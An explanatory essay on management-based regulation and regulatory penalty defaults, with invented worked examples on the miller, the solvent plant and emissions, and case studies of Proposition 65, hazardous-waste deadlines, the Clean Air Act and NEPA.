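# Management-based regulation and penalty defaults: how regulators induce firms to write and disclose their own safety plans

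## The regulator's problem and the four parts of the design

Under management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to analyse the risks of its own operations, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow that plan. The law does not prescribe the technology the firm must use or the result it must reach. Governments have applied the approach to industries including meat processing, chemicals, offshore drilling and railways. It goes by several names. In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a strict version that he called enforced self-regulation. In his version, firms write their own rules, the state approves them and breaking them is punishable by law.

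A penalty default is a rule that lawmakers deliberately make harsher than the regulated party would like, and that applies unless the party makes an alternative arrangement the law accepts. To combine this with management-based regulation, a government can set a harsh rule and let a firm avoid it by writing its own safety plan. The plan must compare well with an official model, and the public must be able to read it.

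### What the regulator does not know

A company that runs a factory knows much more about it than the agency that oversees it does. The company knows what goes into its process, what has gone wrong before and what it would cost to do things differently. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and management-based regulation and penalty defaults are both responses to it.

According to *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), an agency needs to know how serious and how likely a harm is, what causes it, and what firms could do about the cause before it can write a sensible rule. It also needs some estimate of what each measure would achieve and cost. Finding the cause can mean separating several factors. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for example, the US traffic safety agency had to work out how much heat, underinflation, tyre design or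 manufacture, and vehicle design each contributed. Ordinary science can supply some of the information an agency needs, for instance by tracing how a pollutant moves through groundwater. But only the firms know much of the rest, and they have good reason to keep quiet when the facts might lead to a stricter rule. Coglianese and colleagues liken this silence to a collective action problem, because the firms gain as a group if nobody talks, but the silence lasts only while no firm has its own reason to break it.

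An agency that writes detailed rules without this knowledge will get some of them wrong. In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, Karkkainen (2006) traces this complaint through American environmental law, whose early statutes told expert agencies to prescribe in detail how firms should control pollution. He quotes one critic, Daniel Farber, who expected the Environmental Protection Agency to demand more than some industries could manage and too little from others, because no agency can master the economics and technology of dozens of industries.

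Limited staff makes this worse. According to the National Academies' 2018 study *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, the American offshore oil regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They carried out over 20,000 inspections a year, or roughly 160 each, often visiting several facilities in a day with a standard checklist. That pace is workable when every platform has to meet the same requirements, but it leaves no time to study each platform and write a rule to fit it.

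### Three points at which a rule can intervene

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into three stages: planning, action, and outputs. Outputs include the goods the firm sells and the pollution or injuries it causes. A rule can apply to any stage.

Technology-based rules intervene when the firm acts, by telling it what equipment to use or what steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to the output, setting a required result and leaving the method to the firm. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the same 2018 study, gives an example of each. A requirement to put up a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme is technology-based. A requirement that everyone in a building can get out within a set time is performance-based, since the owner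 may meet it with wider stairs, more exits or better drills. A requirement to set up and run a safety management programme, and to revise it regularly, is management-based.

In practice, some regulators call a duty to plan "performance-based", perhaps because it sounds better than "prescriptive". The National Academies point out that a duty to plan is itself prescriptive, because the firm can choose its safeguards but must follow the required management process, with no alternative allowed. They also count a fourth kind of rule, which forbids the harm and penalises the firm if it happens, such as the American employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards.

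Each of the three main kinds of rule has a weakness. A technology-based rule is easy to check, but it may suit some firms badly, and it gives none of them a reason to look for something better. A performance-based rule avoids these problems if someone can measure the result, but it can still leave firms little choice in practice. When the Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its limits on engine exhaust by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit. A management-based rule gives firms the most discretion, so a firm can write a plan that changes nothing.

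### Which kind of rule suits which problem

Coglianese and Lazer observe that any of the three kinds of rule would work if finding and enforcing a good rule cost nothing. A government could then write an infinitely detailed technology rule, or set exactly the right limit on every output. Because rules do cost money to find and enforce, the choice depends on what the government would have to spend to make each kind work. They reduce this to how much it costs to measure the harm and how similar the firms are.

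| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Technology-based rules |
| Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing | Performance-based rules | Management-based rules |

A harm counts as cheap to measure if a reliable stand-in for it is cheap to measure. For example, a regulator can calculate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector on every chimney. Firms count as alike only if they resemble one another today and their methods stay much the same over time. An industry of near-identical firms that all change their process every year therefore belongs in the lower row.

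American pipeline regulation shows three of these situations inside one industry. External corrosion is a well-understood threat to steel pipe, and a low-voltage current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator requires operators to install that protection. Excess pressure can also split a pipe, but operators can choose among grades of steel, wall thicknesses and methods of manufacture, so the regulator gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and leaves the rest to the designer. Damage by diggers and ploughs is harder to deal with because it depends on where the pipe runs, who works the land above it and how many people live nearby. Every operator has to take part in a system that lets people call before they dig, and also has to write its own damage prevention programme. The table therefore applies to individual problems as much as to whole industries, and one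 company may face all three kinds of rule at once.

The argument for the lower right-hand cell is mostly by elimination. A performance-based rule is impractical there because the regulator cannot tell whether a firm has met it. A technology-based rule is undesirable because no one technology is right for most of the firms. The government can still require the people who are able to find out about the risk to investigate it. Coglianese and Lazer add a positive reason. Some precautions would pay for themselves, but firms never discover them because the search costs more than they expect to gain from it. A legal requirement to search removes that obstacle. Other precautions will cost the firm more than they save, and for those the regulator may also have to require the firm to carry out its plan.

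Meat safety is an example of a problem in this cell. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does little to detect microbes, while processing methods were becoming faster and more varied. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each meat and poultry plant to identify the points in its own process where contamination could arise and to set limits and checks for those points. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* for management-based rules for artificial intelligence for the same two reasons: AI systems are varied and fast-changing, and their harmful outputs are hard for an outsider to specify or monitor.

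Eliminating the poor alternatives does not show that planning will work. Coglianese and Lazer caution that firms may know more than the regulator but do not share all of its aims, and that they will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator finds a way to make them.

A regulator that can neither measure the harm nor name the right technology is also poorly equipped to tell a good plan from a bad one. The American offshore regulator had this problem when it began to require safety management systems. Its inspectors knew how to work through a checklist, which is of limited use for judging a management system. The regulator therefore made operators hire independent auditors, but then it needed the skill to evaluate the auditors. The National Academies report that Britain and Norway employ relatively large and expert workforces to oversee fewer than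 500 offshore facilities.

Differences between firms can also weaken the case for requiring them to plan. When the American pipeline regulator extended its planning rules to local gas distribution, the rules applied to hundreds of small utilities, many of which complained that they lacked the engineers to do the planning. They preferred rules that specified what to do.

### Mandatory rules and default rules

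All the rules so far have been mandatory, meaning they apply whatever the firm prefers. They include the ordinary management-based rule, which requires a firm to write a plan.

A default rule applies only if the parties have arranged nothing else. Most of contract law works this way. If a contract of sale doesn't cover some point, the law supplies a term, but the buyer and seller can write their own instead. Karkkainen explains that environmental law usually doesn't let firms substitute their own arrangements, because they would tend to push the costs of their pollution onto other people. Some environmental rules are nevertheless defaults, which a firm may avoid by doing something else that the regulator accepts as a satisfactory substitute. Ideally, the regulator applies an equivalence test, accepting the substitute only if it protects the environment at least as well as the rule would have.

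A technology-based rule becomes a default rule when it includes an equivalence test. For example, the law might require a particular valve or any other device that the firm can show to be as safe. The National Academies ask who has to prove equivalence and whether the regulator can handle the applications if many firms apply. A firm can withhold what it knows if the regulator bears the burden of proof, but has to produce evidence or accept the default if the burden is its own. A harsh default then gives the firm a strong reason to disclose what it knows, which is the central idea in the theory of penalty defaults.

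Under a mandatory planning rule, a firm with a poor plan keeps operating while the agency tries to establish that the plan falls short. If a default rule puts the burden of proof on the firm instead, the firm is subject to the default unless it has an acceptable plan.

### The whole design in one invented plant

Suppose a plant cleans metal parts in open baths of a solvent whose vapour damages the liver when breathed for years. A hundred other plants use the same solvent on different parts and in different buildings. Vapour levels vary with the weather and the job being done, so an inspector learns little from sampling the air on one afternoon, which makes the harm costly to measure.

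The legislature bans the solvent, effective in two years. After that, a plant may keep using the solvent only if it adopts and publishes a plan that protects workers and neighbours at least as well as the environment agency's model plan. The agency writes its model for the most common type of plant and includes lids on the baths, extraction fans and monthly air samples.

The plant's managers find that a different cleaning process would require a new production line, and that a plan would cost far less. Their engineers measure the air for a month and discover that most of the vapour comes from wet parts drying on racks, which the agency had not known and the model plan does not cover. Lids on the baths would get in the way of the crane, so the engineers propose to enclose the racks and leave the baths open. They submit their measurements to show that people will breathe no more vapour than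 under the model plan. The agency agrees, and the plant publishes its plan. A union representative who reads it asks why nobody took samples on the night shift.

The ban is the harsh default. The agency needs to know very little to enforce it, since an inspector only has to look for drums of solvent. The firm's plan draws on what its engineers know, or can find out, about their own building. The agency can compare that plan with the model plan instead of judging it from scratch, and a small plant without engineers can copy the model. Disclosure lets workers and neighbours look for what the agency missed. It can also influence managers directly. Coglianese and Lazer count a duty to disclose as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm their firm does.

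Most real laws contain only some of these four parts. The American meat rules of 1996 require plants to write a plan, and the regulators have published guides to writing one. But the guides are not binding, plants need no advance approval, and the plan is a requirement for all of them, not a way to avoid a harsher rule. The Massachusetts toxics law, as Coglianese and Lazer described it in 2003, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify them. The plans stayed confidential, and the firms did not have to carry them out.

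Other laws have the harsh default but lack another part of the design. The US Endangered Species Act forbids damage to the habitat of a protected species whatever the economic cost, but a landowner can avoid that prohibition with a conservation plan that satisfies the federal wildlife agency. California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses to warn anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen, with penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A business can avoid the duty to warn by keeping exposures below a numerical limit set by the state, and it does not have to write a plan.

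## How a harsh default makes firms disclose what they know

The theory of penalty defaults began in contract law in 1989, when Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. Law schools commonly taught that a court should fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have chosen, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some rules instead seemed to give at least one party a term it would dislike, and therefore a reason to negotiate another. A party that asks for a different term usually has to explain why, which reveals something the other side did not know.

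### The miller and the carrier

Ayres and Gertner's main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. Hadley's mill had a broken shaft, and Baxendale agreed to carry it to a manufacturer who needed it as a model for the replacement. Baxendale was late, and the mill shut down for five days, as Geis (2005) recounts in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*. Hadley sued for the lost profits and failed, because a carrier could not have foreseen them. The resulting rule lets a customer recover unusual losses only if the carrier knew about the special circumstances when it took the job.

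An invented example shows why this rule draws information out. Suppose 100 millers each send a shaft with the same carrier. Ninety keep a spare and lose £10 if the shaft is late, while the other ten have no spare and lose £200. The carrier cannot tell which millers have a spare. With ordinary care, one shaft in ten arrives late. If the carrier spends £5 on a special messenger, only one in fifty does. Competition keeps the carrier's prices down to its costs. Negotiating a special term costs a miller £2 in time and paperwork.

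The messenger cuts the chance of delay by eight percentage points. That saves a high-loss miller £16 on average and an ordinary miller 80 pence, so it is worth spending £5 on the messenger only for a high-loss miller's shaft.

Suppose first that the law makes the carrier pay for every loss. The carrier expects to pay an average of £2.90 a shaft and adds that to everyone's price. A high-loss miller who stays silent gets full cover for £2.90. One who speaks up pays £11, made up of £5 for the messenger, £4 for the remaining risk and £2 for the paperwork. High-loss millers therefore stay silent, no messenger goes, and the ordinary millers pay £2.90 each for cover worth £1.

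Now suppose the law makes the carrier liable only for foreseeable losses, here the ordinary £10. The carrier adds £1 to the price. A high-loss miller who stays silent pays that £1 and bears the other £190 of any loss, an average of £19 a shipment.

| Average cost per shipment, above the basic price | Ordinary miller | High-loss miller who stays silent | High-loss miller who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
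| Law covers all losses | £2.90 | £2.90 | £11 |
| Law covers foreseeable losses only | £1 | £20 | £11 |

Disclosure costs £11 under both rules, but the narrower rule encourages it by making silence costly. It also lowers the total cost for the 100 millers from £290 to £200, because the messenger now goes where it is needed.

The result depends on the cost of a special term and the mix of customers. If a special term cost less than £1.90, ordinary millers would start to opt out of full cover, and the carrier could work out who the others were. The information would then emerge under either rule, but under full cover ninety millers would have to do the paperwork instead of ten. According to Geis, economic theory favours the *Hadley* rule where many customers place a low value on performance and a few place a high one. Where most customers have a lot to lose, full cover may be better.

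Geis tested the rule with marketing research on what people would pay for a pen, a slice of cake and a can of Coca-Cola. He used the results to estimate how much buyers' valuations vary, then simulated both legal rules many times. The *Hadley* rule did better in these simple markets. But it would lose its advantage if high-value buyers were much more likely to suffer unusual losses, if negotiating cost them much more than it cost other buyers, or if most of the gain from better information went to low-value buyers.

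Geis also assumed perfect competition. A carrier with no rivals could respond to a miller's disclosure by raising the price. Disclosure saves the high-loss miller £9, so if the carrier added £10 of profit to the price, the miller would do better to keep quiet. The legal scholar Barry Adler had argued that customers with private information may stay silent under a penalty default even when they are the ones with market power. In *Hadley reprise*, a reply to critics, he agreed "emphatically" that such silence need not be common and that the rule may often bring the information out.

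### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

Lawyers still disagree about whether *Hadley* is an example of a penalty default, or whether there are any examples at all. *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (Posner, 2006) argues that there are none. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Contract Law* (2018), defines a penalty default as a term that most parties would not have wanted. The *Hadley* rule does not fit that definition in the example above, since ninety of the 100 millers prefer it. Boardman, in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, requires only that the term be undesirable to at least one of the parties, so the rule qualifies when applied to the other ten millers, who do not want it.

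Another candidate for a penalty default is the rule that a court will dismiss a claim under a contract that lacks a term the court would need to work out a remedy, such as the quantity of goods. Buyers and sellers who want an enforceable contract therefore have to state the quantity. Schwartz and Scott (2016) call this rule information-forcing, but they class it as a "structural" default, which they list separately from penalty defaults. Boardman's prime candidate is the doctrine that courts read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, which gives an insurer a reason to write a clear policy.

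Ayres answered in the same 2006 symposium with *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. The words "Should Be" were a response to the economist Eric Maskin. In *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, Maskin had set aside what the law does and asked whether there is a theoretical case for such rules. Ayres understood him to claim that they are not efficient.

Maskin's question matters more for regulation than Posner's does. A legislature can enact a penalty default whether or not judges ever created one, but it still needs some reason to think the default will do more good than harm. In 2003 Posner doubted that anyone could measure how much buyers value performance or, having measured it, add up all the effects of a rule. Geis's simulations were a response to that doubt. A regulator choosing a harsh default has the same difficulty because it does not know, among other things,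 what it would cost firms to avoid the default.

### From contracts to regulation

Ayres and John Braithwaite first applied the idea to regulation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. In about two pages, they suggested that firms might bargain their way out of either a majoritarian or a penalty default. Karkkainen notes that they left the idea largely undeveloped.

Karkkainen developed the regulatory penalty default to solve a problem in conservation. Ecologists wanted agencies to treat each policy for a river or an estuary as an experiment and to revise it as they learned. Lawyers and environmental groups feared that an agency free to revise everything would give in to pressure and answer to nobody. In *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults*, Karkkainen (2003) proposed a harsh rule that applies unless the parties agree on a satisfactory alternative. The parties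 could experiment with the alternative, but it would have to meet a minimum standard of environmental performance.

In the 2006 article, Karkkainen extends the argument to environmental regulation in general and describes three effects. One, as in *Hadley*, is that a firm discloses what it already knows because it needs the agency to approve its alternative.

A harsh default can also make a firm produce information that nobody has yet. Hadley knew that his mill would stop without the shaft, but a factory's managers may not know where most of its pollution comes from. Karkkainen thinks a penalty default is especially useful when the firm lacks the information but is in the best position to find it, which he says is common in environmental regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's point about unprofitable searches helps explain why. A harsh default makes more searches worthwhile, because a firm that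 finds an acceptable plan also avoids the default. A manager who suspects that measurements will be embarrassing can usually put them off, but under a harsh default the firm may have no acceptable plan without them.

A harsh default that takes effect on a fixed date also gives firms a reason not to delay. To avoid the default, a firm has to design an alternative, get it approved and start carrying it out before that date, whereas under ordinary rulemaking it can gain from every month of delay.

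### When a firm leaves the default

A simple condition, with invented figures, illustrates how harsh a default has to be. Let D be what the default would cost the firm and p the chance that the authorities really apply it. Let C be the cost of writing an acceptable plan and carrying it out, and S the cost of disclosing it. The firm leaves the default when

p × D > C + S.

A firm that discloses its safety plan may lose trade secrets and face lawsuits over the plan. It may also expect the agency to use whatever it reveals to demand more, and it can't switch regulators. A shipper has the same problem with a monopoly carrier, which can charge more once it learns how much the cargo is worth.

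Suppose a low-cost firm would spend $2 million to write and carry out a plan, and disclosure would cost it another $1 million. For a high-cost firm, the plan would cost $6 million and disclosure $2 million. The low-cost firm will choose the plan over the default once the default's expected cost exceeds $3 million, and the high-cost firm will do so once it exceeds $8 million.

| Default | Cost if applied | Chance it is applied | Expected cost | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
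|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too mild | $2 million | 90% | $1.8 million | No plan | No plan |
| Well set | $12 million | 80% | $9.6 million | Plan | Plan |
| Too harsh to believe | $100 million | 2% | $2 million | No plan | No plan |

The last default is more than eight times as harsh as the well-set one, but the agency receives no plans under it, just as under the mild one. Suppose it would close both firms. Closures would put people out of work, so legislators will probably postpone the date or grant exemptions, and the firms' managers know it. The public is worse off than under the mild default, because the firms carry on as before and wait for a reprieve, whereas the mild default would at least make them follow a mild rule.

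Firms' decisions also affect one another. An agency can apply the default to a few holdouts without much trouble if most of the industry has written plans, but if no firm has, it must shut down the whole industry or leave the default unenforced. Each refusal therefore makes it less risky for the next firm to refuse, and an industry association that can keep its members united in refusing may be able to defeat a default that would have worked on any of them alone.

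The regulator does not need to know the firms' costs exactly. At an 80 percent chance of enforcement, any default that costs more than $10 million will lead both firms to write plans, provided the chance does not fall as the default gets harsher. Judging this is much easier than choosing the right design for each plant, but a regulator that sets the default too low will get plans from only some firms. If the default costs $6 million and has a 90 percent chance of being applied, its expected cost is $5.4 million, so the low-cost firm writes a plan and the high-cost firm does not. The regulator learns little from that refusal, because the firm may face expensive safeguards or may have cheap ones but want to protect a valuable secret.

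Under the equivalence test, a plan has to match the protection the default would give, so a harsher default also makes an acceptable plan more expensive. At the extreme, a ban on a solvent eliminates exposure, so no plan for using the solvent safely can match it and no firm could ever escape the default. A default that severe needs a separate, lower benchmark, such as a model plan. Regulators can then make the default harsher to strengthen a firm's incentive to write a plan, without raising the standard the plan has to meet.

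### How a stricter rule can lower overall performance

A firm can also break the default and hope that nobody notices. *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 1979) analyses that choice, and *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) summarises the argument. A firm compares the cost of complying with the cost of not complying, which is the chance of detection multiplied by what detection would cost it. As a standard gets stricter, the cost of complying climbs steeply while the cost of breaking it stays about the same. The firms that comply perform better, but more firms break the standard. Beyond some point, tightening it lowers the industry's overall performance.

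Suppose fifty new plants and fifty old ones each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A plant that breaks the rule has a one-in-ten chance of a $40 million penalty, so breaking it costs $4 million on average. A 40 percent cut in emissions would cost a new plant $1 million and an old plant $3 million, so all of them comply, and total emissions fall from 10,000 tonnes to 6,000. The government then demands a 60 percent cut, which would cost a new plant $2 million and an old one $6 million. The new plants comply and emit 2,000 tonnes, but the old plants ignore the rule and emit 5,000, so the stricter rule raises total emissions to 7,000 tonnes.

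The turning point differs between firms, and Braithwaite infers that the public may be safer if the standards differ too. If the new plants had to cut emissions by 60 percent and the old ones by 40 percent, all of them would comply and emissions would be 5,000 tonnes. He uses this argument to support enforced self-regulation, in which each firm has its own rules.

A penalty default can get a similar result by giving the old plants a lawful alternative. Suppose the 60 percent cut is the default, but the agency will accept a plan for a 40 percent cut from an old plant. The plan costs $3 million, and breaking the default costs $4 million on average. The old plants will choose the plan if disclosing it costs them less than $1 million.

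No plant in this example expects to lose more than $4 million by ignoring the default, whether obeying it would cost $6 million or $60 million. Once compliance costs more than the expected penalty, making the default harsher has no further effect, and the government has to raise the fine or catch more offenders. The $9.6 million in the earlier table therefore assumes that ignoring the default would cost a firm at least that much.

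### Who judges the substitute

Before a carrier agrees by contract to cover a miller's losses, it will want to know how large they are. The miller has little reason to lie, because he would recover too little for a late shaft if he understated his losses and pay too much for carriage if he overstated them.

A firm asking to leave a regulatory default wants its plan to look safe. If it understates the risk and the agency believes it, the firm saves money while its workers or neighbours breathe the fumes. Those people had no part in the bargain and may never learn that it relied on a bad measurement. A harsh default therefore strengthens the firm's incentive to disclose whatever will win approval. Someone outside the firm has to ask for the remaining information and be able to understand it.

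The law therefore needs stricter conditions for leaving a default when outsiders can get hurt. Ayres, in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls such conditions "altering rules" and argues that lawmakers should consider the harm an opt-out may do to others, along with the costs of opting out and of mistakes. Under *Hadley*, the miller only has to tell the carrier about the special circumstances, but a firm that wants to replace an environmental rule should have to convince someone who represents the people at risk.

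That is usually the agency, which may do the job badly. Karkkainen cites critics of negotiated regulation who fear that firms will game the negotiations, that the most powerful will dominate them, and that the talks will drag on. Karkkainen's earlier article adds that an agency may use the threat of a harsh default to extract benefits for itself from a firm. The firm and the agency may also fail to agree, even when a better alternative exists. A deal between them can also leave out citizens' groups, which is the subject of *Default Rule Opt-Outs and Interest Group Shut-Outs* (Ruhl 2006).

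Karkkainen's main safeguard is the minimum standard that every alternative must meet. His 2003 article recommends raising both the standard and the default over time as regulators learn what is possible. In 2006 he added a right to reopen failing arrangements, adapted from what the legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon call a destabilization right in their work on court-ordered reform of schools and prisons. The agency could use this right, or a citizen could go to court. The firm would then have to renegotiate or face the default again, so it would still have a reason to cooperate after the agency approved its plan.

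## Laws in which a harsh default has been used

A firm will write a plan to escape a harsh default only if it expects someone to apply the default. Some American laws create that expectation by letting private citizens sue. Others set a date on which the default takes effect, or rely on officials who have shown that they will act. The table lists six of these laws, and all but the last are older than the term "penalty default".

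| Law | Harsh default | Way out | Who judges the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 (California, 1986) | Liability for failing to warn people about listed chemicals | Keep exposure below a numerical limit | A state agency sets the limit; without one, a court decides |
| Hazardous-waste land ban (1984) | No disposal on land after a fixed date | Treat the waste to a federal standard | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
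| Clean Air Act | A federal plan for the state's air | A state plan that meets federal air standards | EPA |
| National Environmental Policy Act (1969) | A long environmental impact statement | Change the project until its impact is not significant | The agency behind the project, subject to court review |
| Endangered Species Act (1973, amended 1982) | No harm to protected animals or their habitat | A habitat conservation plan | US Fish and Wildlife Service |
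| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Limits on a bank's growth and business | A credible plan for winding the bank up | Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), jointly |

### Proposition 65 and private lawsuits

Proposition 65 requires "clear and reasonable" warnings about carcinogens and reproductive toxins. A shop can usually comply with a label. Complying is harder for a factory, because its manager may not know how far the fumes drift, who breathes them or whether a newspaper notice will reach those people. Juries decide whether a warning was good enough. Karkkainen reports that plaintiffs have successfully challenged notices on factory gates, in newspapers and in mass mailings.

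A business does not have to warn about an exposure if it can prove that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, that means at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. A group sued dentists for failing to warn patients about the mercury in their fillings, but offered no evidence that the fillings did any harm. A California appeal court held that the dentists still had to prove there was no significant risk.

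Anyone may bring such a case after giving 60 days' notice, unless a public prosecutor is already pursuing it. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) reports 22,000 notices and more than 5,000 lawsuits, of which public authorities brought only a few hundred. A successful private plaintiff can recover legal fees and keeps a quarter of any penalty. The penalty can reach $2,500 per violation, and plaintiffs argue that every exposure without a warning is a separate violation. On that reading, a shop that exposed 200 customers a day without a warning for 30 days would have committed 6,000 violations and could owe up to $15 million. Courts can award far less, but a business can be sued even when the state is too busy to bring a case. *Lawsuit claims California store receipts contain toxic chemical* (Grabish, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a group was suing hundreds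 of Californian businesses over their receipt paper.

A business can avoid this uncertainty by staying below a numerical limit, but only if the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) has set one for the chemical. Without a limit, firms were open to lawsuits, so they had reason to hand over their data and get a limit set rather than delay.

Karkkainen counted nearly 300 limits by 2006. Most of them were set quickly, Roe reports in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy* (2002). California officially published 282 limits in January 1994, but the list was largely complete and in use by early 1992, four years after enforcement began. For 140 of the chemicals, officials used an expedited method that no court had tested. By 2002 no firm had challenged any of the limits in court. California spent about $5 million a year on the work, while EPA spent about $81 million a year on chemical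 risk assessment over the same period and produced at most a tenth as many standards.

Roe was the principal author of Proposition 65, so he had an interest in its success, but he addresses several rival explanations. Political support cannot account for the pace, because the governor for most of the period had campaigned against the measure. At least some limits were also strict enough to matter. The limit for lead, 0.5 micrograms a day, was at least ten times stricter than various federal standards, and makers of taps, pottery and antacids had to do a lot of work to meet it.

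The comparison with EPA is less fair than it looks. California saved money by taking most of its science from EPA's files. Its limits also determine only which firms must give warnings, while many federal standards require firms to cut emissions, which gives industry more reason to fight them in court.

Once a limit exists, firms want to keep it. In 2015 an environmental group sued to make OEHHA repeal the lead limit and lost on appeal (Justia, *Mateel Environmental Justice Foundation v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*). The state's chamber of commerce had feared that without the limit, firms would have to put a warning on every product containing any lead or spend hundreds of thousands of dollars establishing their own safe level (CalChamber, *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65*).

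There are now "over 300" limits, according to OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65*, so the pace of setting them dropped sharply after the first few years. The state's list now contains about 900 chemicals, most of which have no limit. A business that exposes people to one of those must warn them or show for itself that the risk is insignificant. The industries with the most to lose probably pressed for their limits first, and many others may have found it cheaper to warn.

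Roe also cites the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories report their emissions of certain chemicals. Between 1988 and 1997, reported air emissions of the carcinogens and reproductive toxins on California's list fell by about 85 percent in California and about 50 percent in the rest of the country. The factories supplied these figures themselves, and some of the fall may be creative accounting. California also had stricter air-pollution rules than most states and voters who cared more about the environment. Roe answers that those influences should have cut emissions of other chemicals faster in California too, but emissions of chemicals outside Proposition 65 fell there by roughly the national 50 percent.

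That is a good argument against a general Californian effect, but it does not rule out a cause that affected only the most dangerous chemicals. One possible cause is California's "hot spots" act of 1987, which required factories to report toxic air emissions and notify their neighbours of significant risks. The figures are percentages of each area's 1988 emissions, as Environmental Defense Fund's *Air Emissions of Specific Toxic Chemicals* points out, so they do not show how many tonnes of pollution Californians avoided. Proposition 65 may well have caused part of the 35-point difference, but nobody can say how much.

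Later research by Kristin Knox and colleagues at the Silent Spring Institute measured chemicals in people's bodies. It found that levels fell both in California and across the country after the state listed a chemical, according to Environmental Health News' *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians’ exposures*. Levels may have fallen nationwide partly because manufacturers prefer to sell a single version of a product. In interviews cited in OEHHA's *Informing Californians’ Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, more than half of the manufacturers who had changed a product for California also sold the new version elsewhere. But the nationwide decline makes it hard to separate the effect of California's law from other causes. The Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* discloses that some of the study's funding came from payments in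 Proposition 65 cases.

Most Californians know Proposition 65 for its warnings. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) describes a 20-inch sign telling drivers that the air in a parking garage can expose them to chemicals that cause cancer and birth defects. Few drivers will turn round, so the sign costs the garage almost nothing. OEHHA also supplies approved wording, which protects a business from disputes over whether its warning was clear. A business can put up the sign without finding out whether anyone is at risk. The law works better where a warning would put customers off. Makers of taps, crystal glassware and foil caps for wine bottles took the lead out of their products to avoid labelling them.

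Polsky and Schwarzman, who defend Proposition 65, report that both its supporters and its critics worry about over-warning. A proposed cancer warning for coffee attracted ridicule, and the state exempted coffee. The law firm Steptoe argues in *OEHHA’s Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update* that the warnings make people believe a product causes cancer, even when the evidence comes only from animals. The duty to warn is also vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In 2020 a federal court blocked the warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because it compelled businesses to make a disputed statement.

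### Deadlines in waste and air law

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with EPA, which had done very little for a decade about standards for disposing of hazardous waste. Congress therefore banned land disposal of such waste, one category at a time and on fixed dates, unless the waste had undergone treatment that met an EPA standard. If EPA had not set a standard for a category by its date, waste in that category could not lawfully be disposed of on land.

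EPA issued every standard on time. Waste companies also needed the standards, so they had reason to supply data and not obstruct the agency. EPA was able to write the standards needed to avoid the ban, so firms didn't have to seek a postponement, which would have required a new act of Congress. Without that option, firms might have expected Congress to postpone such a disruptive ban, and it might have failed.

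A deadline prompts action only if someone wants to avoid what happens when it passes. Under some licensing laws, an applicant automatically receives a permit if the agency fails to decide in time. Karkkainen observes that an agency may be content to let this happen because it saves the staff some work.

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets limits for common pollutants in outdoor air, and each state then has three years to submit a plan for meeting them. EPA has a year to approve or reject the plan. If the state has not produced an acceptable one, EPA must impose a federal plan within two years. States dislike federal plans, even though they need not be stricter than the states' own, mainly because EPA then decides how much of the burden falls on their power stations, factories or drivers.

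Almost every state has written a plan that EPA approved. Between 1983 and 2002, carbon monoxide in the air fell by 65 percent and sulphur dioxide by 54 percent. Some of that improvement came from federal rules for new cars and power stations, not from the state plans. In 2003 about 126 million Americans still lived in areas that missed at least one standard.

Critics doubt that EPA has the staff or money to write plans for many states at once, which makes the threat weaker if states refuse together. EPA also judges each plan largely on the state's own pollution inventory and forecasts, so a state can make its prospects look better than they are. Courts may also block a federal plan. In 2023 EPA issued one for 23 states that it said had failed to deal with pollution drifting across their borders. States and industries sued, and the Supreme Court suspended the plan in June 2024.

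### Impact statements that agencies pay to avoid

The National Environmental Policy Act applies to the federal government's own projects and to private ones that need federal approval. An agency must write an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress expected agencies to learn from these statements and choose better projects. But the statements became so long and expensive that agencies looked for ways to avoid them. An agency planning a road through a wetland, for example, might move the road, add drainage and conclude in a much shorter assessment that the remaining harm is not significant.

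Agencies issued about 50,000 findings of no significant impact a year in the 1990s. In a 1993 survey, nine agencies said that between 11 and 50 percent of their short assessments ended in a finding that depended on added protections. Two others reported 80 and 95 percent. Karkkainen considers this an accidental penalty default, because a procedure meant to inform agencies led them to reduce harm to avoid it.

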